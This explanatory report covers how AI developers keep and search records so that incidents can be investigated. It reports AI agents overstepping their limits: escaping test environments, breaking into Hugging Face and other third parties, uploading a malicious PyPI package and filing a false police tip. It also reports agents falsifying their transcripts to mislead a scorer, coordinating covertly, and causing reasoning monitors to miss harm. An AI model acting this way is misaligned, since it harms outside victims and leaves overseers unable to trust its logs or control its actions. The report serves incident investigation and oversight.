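Tesla concluded too much from a search that found nothing. The snapshot might never have arrived, or it might have arrived but been missing from the indexes, and only a source outside the indexes could show which. The car's computers were such a source, but Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not access them while the police had them. A surveyor could also have tested the indexes by taking other snapshots from the servers and checking whether each had an entry.

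The missing data might have helped Tesla. The recovered video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee, while Tesla's lawyer told the jury the data was "amazingly helpful" because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the dispute over the data had unfairly turned the jury against it, but Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed. *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry in July 2026.

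### The original AlexNet code

Sometimes a record can be found only with help from the people who made it. AlexNet is an image-recognition model that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. Its victory in a 2012 contest persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks. In 2020, Hansen Hsu, a curator at the Computer History Museum in California, asked Krizhevsky whether the museum could publish the original code. As Hsu recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025), Krizhevsky passed the request to Hinton, who was then at Google. Google owned the code because it had bought the three researchers' company. Hinton found the right team there, and the museum released the code in March 2025 after five years of negotiation.

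The museum also had to determine which code was the original. AlexNet had gone through many versions, and many of the projects with that name on the code-sharing site GitHub are reconstructions from the published paper. Google's team helped the museum identify the 2012 version.

The code's makers knew whom to ask, so it was not lost in the way that Tesla's snapshot was. But an outsider with only a list of Google's files might not have found it, or might have chosen the wrong version. The search also depended on the makers being reachable and willing to help, and an incident investigator could not wait five years. If a developer records the exact code version behind every published result, nobody has to rely on the makers' memories to identify it.

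### Anthropic's fourth incident

In July 2026 Anthropic searched a much larger collection of records. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether Claude had reached the internet during Anthropic's own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. By 30 July, when it published the report, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

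The review missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Staff identified the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was to investigate the incidents. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

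SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that in that run, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from doing so. It then entered a third party's system over the internet, gained administrator-level access and read one person's private information. The run ended only when its computing budget ran out. Anthropic later judged this incident less worrying than the other three, but it was serious enough that the July review should have found it.

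A records survey that started from the list of suppliers might have found the January run sooner. All four incidents took place in environments built by the testing company Irregular. A list of every run in those environments, checked against Irregular's own list, would probably have included the January run even if a search program had found nothing suspicious in it. Assembling transcripts for METR had a similar advantage, because staff had to consider which ones belonged in the set. The agreement with METR also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which lets METR check whether the set is complete.

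Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as reinforcement learning environments, the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts) and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The two scans found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

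Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the scans would catch an unknown one. Scans with an 80% chance of catching each serious incident would still find all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Anthropic knew about the four incidents before it designed the scans, and all four came from one supplier's environments. The scans might do worse on a different kind of incident, or on a transcript that has no web address because software cut it short.

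### Transcripts that nobody read

A company can know where its transcripts are without knowing what they contain. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes as they ran, but afterwards it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, which could easily miss a single incident.

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work, including some websites belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

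In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If Anthropic had deleted such transcripts after 30 days, it might never have found the case.

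Finding more storage accounts would not have shortened that delay, so a survey should also note who reads each series, how often and what they look for. If agents can reach the live internet, a program could read their transcripts as they work and alert a person whenever an agent submits a form on a website outside the test.

### Estimating how much is still missing

Comparing two separate surveys gives an estimate of how many record series were missed, though not which ones. Ecologists count fish the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose one team finds 90 series at a company through interviews, another finds 60 through invoices and storage accounts, and 45 series appear on both lists.

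The interview team found 45 of the storage team's 60 series, or 75%. If it was equally good at finding everything else, its 90 series are 75% of the total:

90 ÷ 0.75 = (90 × 60) ÷ 45 = 120

Together, the teams found 90 + 60 − 45 = 105 different series, which leaves about 15 of an estimated 120 unfound. Because chance affects the overlap, the total is uncertain, and a standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 108 to 132 series, or 3 to 27 unfound.

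This calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a series on one team's list is no more or less likely than any other series to be on the other team's list. The assumption often fails because some series are easier for everyone to find. Suppose the company also has 40 series in private chat rooms that neither team can open. The true total is then 160, with 55 unfound, but the calculation still gives 15 unfound. The estimate will also be too low if the storage team starts from the interview team's list, because this inflates the overlap.

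If the teams divide the work between them, the estimate will instead be too high. With only 15 series in common, it would rise to 360, even if the company held far fewer. The teams also have to recognise when they have found the same series. If they used different names for five of the shared series and counted them separately, the overlap would fall to 40 and the estimate would rise to 135, with 25 unfound.

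Blind spots that both teams share are hard to avoid, so a company should usually treat the estimate as a minimum. The estimate also does not measure how important the records are, and the one series that matters to an investigator could be among the 15.

The formula can be misleading when the searches are not independent, as in Anthropic's case. The July review found three serious incidents, and the wider scan found those three and one more, but Anthropic already knew of all four when it designed the wider scan. The numbers are also far too small for a reliable estimate. The formula gives (3 × 4) ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean that none were left to find.

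### Whether AI search can replace a survey

Anthropic's wider scan would have been impractical by hand. At ten minutes each, reading the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would take about 1.5 million hours, or a year's work for some 770 people. A language model can also draft descriptions of series, match different names for the same test, and spot transcripts that stop in the middle of a task. A developer has little reason to do these slow parts of a survey by hand.

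Even so, running a model over everything would be expensive. At the 400 KB per transcript assumed earlier, 481 million transcripts contain roughly 48 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as the smaller Apertus 1.5 model was trained on. A developer will therefore probably use a cheap filter first, as Anthropic did, and the model will process only what the filter lets through.

An AI search also covers only the places someone has connected it to, so it will miss a supplier's server, a closed account or an engineer's private notes unless somebody knows to include them. It is poor at discovering that a record was never made. If managers approved the last release in a meeting where nobody took notes, an interviewer who asks about the approval may quickly learn this, but a search of the company's files would return nothing, much as Tesla's search of its indexes did.

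The contents of a transcript can also mislead a model that reads it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' written reasoning and found that the monitors would have missed its most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public website. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to judge that no real harm was occurring. The monitor would have needed the network logs as well.

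AI search is better used alongside a survey built on interviews, invoices and contracts. The two are likely to miss different things, which makes the estimate of what remains unfound more reliable. To measure how well the AI search works, someone outside the search team could place 50 harmless test transcripts, each with signs of internet access, in storage around the company before the search starts, including in the folders of dissolved teams. If the search finds 40 of them, it is catching about 80% of transcripts like these, and the locations of the other ten show where to look next.

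## How gaps in the records weaken an investigation

Even a thorough search may leave a company without some of the records an investigator wants. How much this matters depends on what the investigator is trying to explain and what other evidence survives. The case for keeping records rests on three premises:

- To explain an incident, investigators have to rule out other explanations that fit the known facts.
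- Ruling out an explanation takes evidence that would look different if the explanation were true, and often only a particular record contains it.
- Nobody can recreate many of these records after the event.

If the premises hold, a single missing record can leave investigators unable to choose between several explanations. But each premise has exceptions, which past investigations help identify.

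### Ruling out other explanations

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files. It may have followed hidden instructions on a web page, or it may have misunderstood a reasonable request. The deletion fits both explanations, so investigators would want to see the page as the agent saw it. Assume they consider the explanations equally likely at first. If the page would contain suspicious text in 95% of cases of hidden instructions and 5% of misunderstandings, finding such text would raise the odds of hidden instructions from 1:1 to 19:1. If nobody kept the page, and the other logs would look the same either way, studying those logs would leave the odds at 1:1.

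A missing record is evidence for one explanation over another only if the record is more likely to be missing under that explanation. If a rule automatically erased every record after 30 days, the gap supports neither explanation. But when a single record is missing from an otherwise complete set, someone may have removed it.

Investigators don't always need to establish why a model acted as it did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's four incidents would probably not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Anthropic could fix this without knowing why its models attacked real systems. But the models' reasons matter for predicting what they would do in a job that requires internet access, and fixing the test environment provides no evidence about that.

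### A pipeline and a door plug

Physical evidence can sometimes replace a record. On 9 September 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. PG&E's records described the section that broke as seamless pipe, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that it had a lengthwise welded seam and included several short pieces, some with incomplete welds. Investigators could find the defect in a laboratory because the broken pipe survived. They had no physical substitute for the missing construction records from 1956, which might have shown where the short pieces came from.

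In January 2011, the US National Transportation Safety Board urged PG&E to search for its pipeline records, which it said should be "traceable, verifiable, and complete". The US pipeline regulator later explained that a record is traceable if it links clearly to original information about the pipe, verifiable if separate documents confirm it, and complete if a signature, date or other mark shows that it is final. An evaluation score would meet a similar standard if it could be traced to a particular run, the transcripts confirmed it, and someone had signed off the final version.

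On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Investigators could tell from the undamaged bolt holes that four bolts had been missing before the plug moved. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair rivets, and a photograph that staff shared showed it back in place with bolts missing. Boeing had no record that the plug had been opened, and its security system had overwritten the video from those days. Investigators never established who had opened the plug.

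The missing removal record also contributed to the accident, because a record would have prompted an inspection after workers closed the plug. In its final report in 2025, the board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight. Investigators could learn from the absence of a record because Boeing's rules required one. If an AI developer has no rule about which actions to log, an investigator can learn much less from a gap.

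In both accidents, investigators could tell from the wreckage what had failed, but not who had done the work or why. After an AI incident, the closest equivalent is the checkpoint, which contains no record of any particular run.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Many of its tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. They also used Artifactory to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files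 through Artifactory, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most seem to have wanted clues about how the test was scored.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it with its agents on 20 July, while investigating an alert about activity inside its own network. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced, among files that the agents had stored on a third company's service. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account at the third company. The two companies identified the source by comparing their separate records.

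OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the evidence. They spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. At their request, OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The full set of entries arrived late on the last day of the first visit. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search is more likely to find agents that took part openly and may miss others that helped prepare the intrusion, though it is a sensible way to begin.

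### Tracing 100 messages

To estimate how much activity its transcripts left out, METR checked them against the message board. An agent had written each message, so a complete set of transcripts would show every message being written. On its second visit, METR drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the writers. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the search found the writers of only three of those.

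OpenAI repeated the search more thoroughly and found six of the 15. It then took a larger sample, narrowed it to about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, the transcripts probably covered about 30% of the relevant activity. METR had warned in its draft report that it might be missing important events.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had chosen with a simple text search for the message board's location. Some were already in the earlier set, and together the two sets held about 1,300. METR drew another 100 messages and repeated the test:

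| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Some messages were missing from the transcripts, either because the transcript ended before the agent wrote the message or because a reset of the agent's working environment had erased that part. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only slightly more than 90%. A separate calculation suggested that resets had erased 3–4% of these agents' activity after they found the board.

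METR traced 93 of the 100 sampled actions, which is consistent with a true share of about 86% to 97%. The method covers only activity that left a message on this board. Agents shared some material elsewhere, and the sample could not include an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting. Other investigators could still use the method wherever two systems have separately recorded the same activity. It resembles comparing two records surveys, except that METR did not have to assume that gaps in the transcripts were independent of gaps in the board's records.

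The larger set of records changed the findings. METR learned on its third visit that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, although it also searched harder for tampering that time. It could follow the larger joint projects from one agent to the next for the first time, because it could see who had written and read most of the messages.

### Missing times and false entries

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. METR therefore looked for places where a transcript happened to include the current time, for example in a reply from a website. It estimated the other times by assuming that the actions between two known times were evenly spaced.

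METR tested the method about 139,000 times, each time hiding one known time and estimating it from neighbouring ones. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. This test overrepresents the parts of transcripts where known times are close together, so METR also chose 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the exact times. The times METR had read directly from the transcripts were accurate to within seconds, and its estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

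An error of a few minutes in estimated times can make it hard to tell which agent influenced which, even if it makes little difference to a history of a four-day attack. At least three agents seem to have falsified entries before another agent publicised a way to do it. METR could not tell whether the earlier agents had discovered the method independently or whether its estimated times were wrong.

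Falsified entries are a more serious problem. Agents believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they looked for ways to mislead it. METR found at least 96 transcripts (slightly over 7%) showing a tool call or result that did not match what had happened. All the falsifications it found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out more skilful ones, which would be harder to detect. It found no case in which an agent had changed an earlier entry.

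OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That appears to contradict METR, which found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs. Both statements could also be true of the same logs, if the logging system accurately stored entries that were already false and nobody changed them afterwards. Such a log would have integrity but not reliability, like the transcript that says "email sent" when the server has rejected the email. The two organisations could resolve this by examining a few of the 96 transcripts together.

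### Missing records and limits on access

Some of the evidence METR lacked no longer existed. Other evidence was missing because OpenAI withheld it, could not retrieve it in time, or had agreed to a narrower investigation.

| What METR lacked | What happened to it | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of transcripts from before a reset | The reset erased them | Missing record |
| True account of falsified steps | The transcript recorded something else | Unreliable record |
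| Ends of some transcripts | Unknown | Unclear |
| Exact times of most actions | OpenAI retrieved 20 and said the rest would take too long | Cost of retrieval |
| Messages from before 6 July | OpenAI says it preserved the old storage | Probably access |
| The main model | OpenAI encrypted it and restricted its use | Access |
| Details of how the main model was trained | OpenAI redacted some of them | Access |
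| Events after 13 July | OpenAI and METR agreed to leave them out | Scope |

The messages from before 6 July may well still exist, though they are easy to mistake for lost. Agents had been leaving them in Artifactory since May, and heavy use by agents put it out of action on 4 July. According to METR, OpenAI switched to a new copy of Artifactory on 6 July, which wiped the cache and erased every earlier message. The new copy started empty, but OpenAI reports that it had taken the old system offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. OpenAI's timeline also dates the first message to 17:06 UTC on 12 May, which would be difficult without some surviving record.

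METR saw one transcript from before the change and no board activity between 26 June and 6 July. OpenAI assured METR that no critical steps were missing from that period, but METR could not check this. A later investigator with legal powers might be able to, provided OpenAI keeps the old storage, but could not recover the parts of transcripts that resets erased.

The main model, an internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents in METR's data, also still exists. OpenAI had good reason to block access to it after it broke into another company, and OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. METR therefore could not test how the model would have behaved if, for example, the board had been empty, and had to infer the agents' motives from their actions and written reasoning.

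OpenAI's redactions appear to have done less damage. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that, apart from the omissions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

Better records would not have solved every problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

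At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs but does not know which one. The logs of whatever system started and stopped the tests might settle this, if OpenAI has kept them.

The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's response. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, where they found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise the message board's significance, and that it is still reviewing how it handled the warning signs. To explain the advice of 27 June, an investigator would need the alert, the staff's messages and any guidance they were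 following. No outsider has published an examination of these records.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI was unusually open for a company in an emergency. It brought in METR during its own investigation, supplied over a thousand transcripts without redactions, and let METR question nine researchers. When the tracing test showed how much was missing, OpenAI confirmed the problem and provided more. METR called this an excellent precedent. It also admitted that knowing its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators had affected some of its judgements in drafting and negotiating redactions.

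OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, models that had learned to persist, and messages that drew agents away from their own goals. Its evidence on the tasks is that no model had solved 198 of the 898 it used, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

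Impossible tasks may not alone explain why the agents joined the board. Agents with impossible tasks presumably also worked for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join. To separate the two explanations, an investigator could compare agents that had the same budget but different tasks. This would require records of the task, budget and length of every run, including the runs of agents that never found the board. METR's final set of transcripts could not support this comparison, because OpenAI had selected those transcripts for their contact with the board.

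To find the origin of the behaviour in training, OpenAI also searched the stored reasoning and actions from millions of runs. It found that agents had increasingly tried to probe off-limits infrastructure during one of the training runs behind the main model. In some tasks, this probing had led to success and training had rewarded it. Nobody could have reached this explanation from the finished model alone. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders have not checked it because the training was outside METR's scope.

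### How Anthropic revised its explanation

Anthropic had more evidence to draw on when it reconsidered the attacks its models had made during security tests. On 30 July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to have believed their targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew part of this explanation. Faulty environments had still let the models out, but the company now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

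In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model had repeatedly referred to a simulation, so there were two obvious explanations. It may have mistakenly believed the upload was simulated, or it may have been willing to go ahead even if the upload was real. A transcript of its reasoning fits both explanations, so the transcript alone cannot show which is correct.

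Anthropic had kept the transcript and the model, so it could return to a chosen point, change what the model saw and let it continue, a method it calls resampling. An honest mistake about what is real should become less common as the evidence grows stronger. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed itself to the upload. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on acting against its original targets stayed at about 45%.

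Anthropic then added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet. With that line, the model never continued the upload by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do it. The model therefore seems to have needed certainty, rather than strong evidence, that the system was live before it would stop. This fits neither of the simple explanations, and Anthropic could not have discovered it by rereading the transcript.

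Other tests used the same stored material. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated such evidence as real in only about 1% of cases. Anthropic also inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

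These results are limited because another model simulated the tool replies in the longer continuations, and other models graded many of the results. The resampled runs also started from the earlier part of the transcript, so the model may have been continuing a pattern already there. Good records improved Anthropic's explanation but did not complete it, since Anthropic looked for a root cause in training and found no single one.

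METR's account of the Hugging Face attack relies more heavily on what agents wrote about their motives. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made strong claims in July about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. The same caution applies to the finding that OpenAI's agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, although the pattern of their actions and messages also supports that finding.

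### The access METR asks for

In July 2026, METR published a post on investigating AI propensities, meaning what models tend to do, after an incident. According to METR's later summary, the post set out the questions an independent investigation could answer. Six of the seven questions agreed with OpenAI closely matched questions in the post. These covered which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had contributed.

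The agreement left out three topics from the post, and each would have required further access:

- To find out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, METR would have needed transcripts from other tests and from training.
- To learn whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, it would have needed to run the model.
- To explain how the behaviour arose, it would have needed training records and probably earlier checkpoints.

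METR could request data from OpenAI but could not search OpenAI's systems. On 3 August, it sent a detailed list of the datasets that would let it verify completeness. OpenAI said that assembling them would take substantial extra time, and METR agreed to proceed without them if it could state the limitations. After the second visit, METR sent a revised list, and OpenAI agreed to provide most of it. An investigator who arrived a year later might make a second request and find that the missing material had been deleted.

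METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it considers necessary. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would get the same access to internal systems as employees. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents.

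METR's work on Anthropic shows how much the terms of a review can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on much wider access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions had been made. Wide access helps investigators reach a sound conclusion, but readers may still have to take much of it on trust.

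### Could a rerun replace the record?

A developer might argue that it doesn't need old transcripts if it keeps the model and the test environment, because it can run the test again. Rerunning a test works well for measuring how often a model tends to act in a certain way, which a transcript of a single run can't show. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

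The resampling experiments needed the original transcript as a starting point. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, and Anthropic could return to the moment before the upload only because it had a record of everything that came before. Without that record, it would have had to start from the beginning and hope that the model took a similar path. If an incident depended on ten points at which the model was equally likely to go either way, a new run would follow the whole path about once in 1,024 attempts (0.5¹⁰), and each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

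Reruns can also mislead investigators about what a model originally did. One of Anthropic's internal research models broke into outside systems, then realized that they were real and stopped. When Anthropic resampled the run, the model usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Investigators with only the reruns would probably have concluded that the model had continued the attack, but they would also have needed the reruns to see that the model was less safe than the transcript suggested.

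A rerun also cannot identify the victims, so Anthropic needed records of the original run to find out whose systems Claude had entered and notify the owners. Sometimes a rerun is impossible or unwise, as with the research model that OpenAI locked away.

### Does live monitoring matter more?

A developer might prefer to spend its money on monitors that watch agents as they work, because preventing an attack is better than explaining it afterwards. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents.

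Text transcripts are so cheap to store that a large developer rarely has to choose between keeping them and monitoring live. If a company could afford only one, live monitoring would probably prevent more harm, but its effect depends on how people respond to alerts. OpenAI's security tools raised an alert on 27 June, for example, and the test continued.

Developers also need old transcripts to check whether their monitors work. OpenAI has a system that reviews its agents' riskier actions. When the company ran it on transcripts from the attack, it found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Anthropic found the weakness in its own monitors from the Mythos 5 transcript. Neither company could have done this from the alerts alone. The alerts are also worth keeping, along with a note of who responded and why. Without these records, an investigator could not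 learn that someone had noticed the problem in June and let the test go on.

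## Where AI developers' records differ from archival holdings

Archivists developed most of their methods while working with letters, files and registers, which people can read without a machine and don't usually need urgently. The METR team at OpenAI faced transcripts that were often millions of tokens long, a model it could not run, and logs that agents had partly falsified. Many archival methods still work under these conditions, some need adapting, and a few would make matters worse.

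### Scale

METR used about $400,000 worth of model time to investigate some 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. At that rate, investigating the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned would cost about $144 billion. Investigating only the 9.2 million that its first scan flagged would cost about $2.8 billion.

These figures are only illustrative, because the $300 per transcript covered several sweeps for different purposes, estimates of missing times and analysis of the message board. The transcripts were also unusually long. If they averaged 5 million tokens, a more ordinary transcript of 100,000 tokens would cost $6 at the same price per token, and 481 million of them would cost $2.9 billion. Reading those 48 trillion tokens once with a cheap model, at an assumed $0.10 per million, would cost about $5 million. It would take 83 days at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest rate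 OpenAI eventually allowed METR's agents.

No national archive has read everything it holds. Archives instead describe each series and let readers choose what to open, and this still works. However, readers can choose sensibly only if the description indicates what is inside, and a run that ended in a break-in may look just like the other runs in its series. Developers therefore also need a few facts about each item, such as which tools the agent used and which network addresses it contacted. If software had saved those addresses separately during each run, Anthropic could have replaced much of its first scan with a database query.

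### Weights and test environments have to be run

Unlike a letter, a checkpoint can't be understood just by looking at it, because the reader sees only numbers. Space agencies developed the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), a reference model for preserving information, with such material in mind, and ISO adopted it as ISO 14721. An archive that follows OAIS first decides who its future readers (the "designated community") will be. It must then keep enough information for them to understand the material without help from the people who made it.

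OAIS uses the term "representation information" for whatever turns stored bits into something meaningful. For a satellite's temperature readings, this includes the file format, the units and the sensor's calibration. The file that explains the format may need an explanation too, so the chain continues until it reaches something the readers already know. The archive stores the content, its representation information and several kinds of description together in one package. For a checkpoint, the package might look like this:

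| Part of the OAIS package | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Content | The weights |
| Representation information | Number format; code for the model's structure; the program that splits text into tokens; the software, drivers and type of chip needed to run it |
| Reference | Checkpoint identifier |
| Provenance | The training run, and everyone who has held a copy |
| Context | Earlier and later checkpoints; tests run on this one |
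| Fixity | A digital fingerprint of each file, to show whether it has changed |
| Access rights | Who may run the model, and for what purpose |

OAIS suits AI developers well, especially if they name incident investigators as a designated community. But it is only a framework, so someone still has to supply a machine that can run the model.

Archivists have two main ways to keep old software usable. Migration converts it to work on newer systems. Emulation uses a program that imitates the old computer, so the original software runs unchanged. The Internet Archive, for example, uses emulation to let visitors play 1980s computer games in a web browser. An emulated computer is much slower than the computer it runs on, but this hardly matters for a home computer from 1985, because modern ones are thousands of times faster. A large AI model already needs many of the fastest chips available, so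 emulating them would be impractically slow for years.

An investigator who arrives after one year can probably rent the same type of chip. After ten years, migration is more promising, since weights are numbers and engineers can rewrite the software that multiplies them. They then have to check the result, because a small mistake can change a model's behaviour, as the Apertus team found when its conversion software dropped a setting. To prepare for this check, a developer could store a thousand prompts with the original model's probabilities for each possible next token. If the rewritten version gives nearly the same probabilities, it is probably faithful.

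A preserved copy of a model will seldom reproduce an earlier output exactly, and neither will the original model. Outputs can vary even when the sampling settings remove all randomness from the choice of tokens. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a computer that keeps three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order. In 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. Software that fixed the order made all 1,000 answers identical but ran more slowly. A developer could reasonably accept the slower speed for its most important evaluations.

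Tonkin and Tourte's *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems* cites research showing that the same machine-learning experiment is likely to give significantly different results on different cloud platforms. So if a model scores 62% in the original test and 57% in a rerun, an investigator can't assume that anyone misreported the first score.

A test environment that sits entirely on one ordinary computer is easier to preserve than a model, because a virtual machine can run a frozen copy of it for many years. Whatever an environment contacts, such as a package store or a website, is harder to preserve. Tonkin and Tourte list the loss of particular versions of services and software libraries among the obstacles to repeating AI research. Web archivists solve a similar problem by saving each server's replies and playing them back later. Testing software could do the same, but only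 for requests that the agent made in the original run.

### Commitments to keep weights

Some developers have promised to keep their models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic will also interview each model before retirement and preserve the transcript with a report on the model's use. Its reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to them, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and concern that some models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement. Keeping these records would also help incident investigations, which Anthropic did not mention.

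On 5 January 2026, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through its full retirement process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use the model, and others can request access. Anthropic has not promised continued access to every model because the cost of running models rises roughly in proportion to their number, though storing their weights is cheap by comparison.

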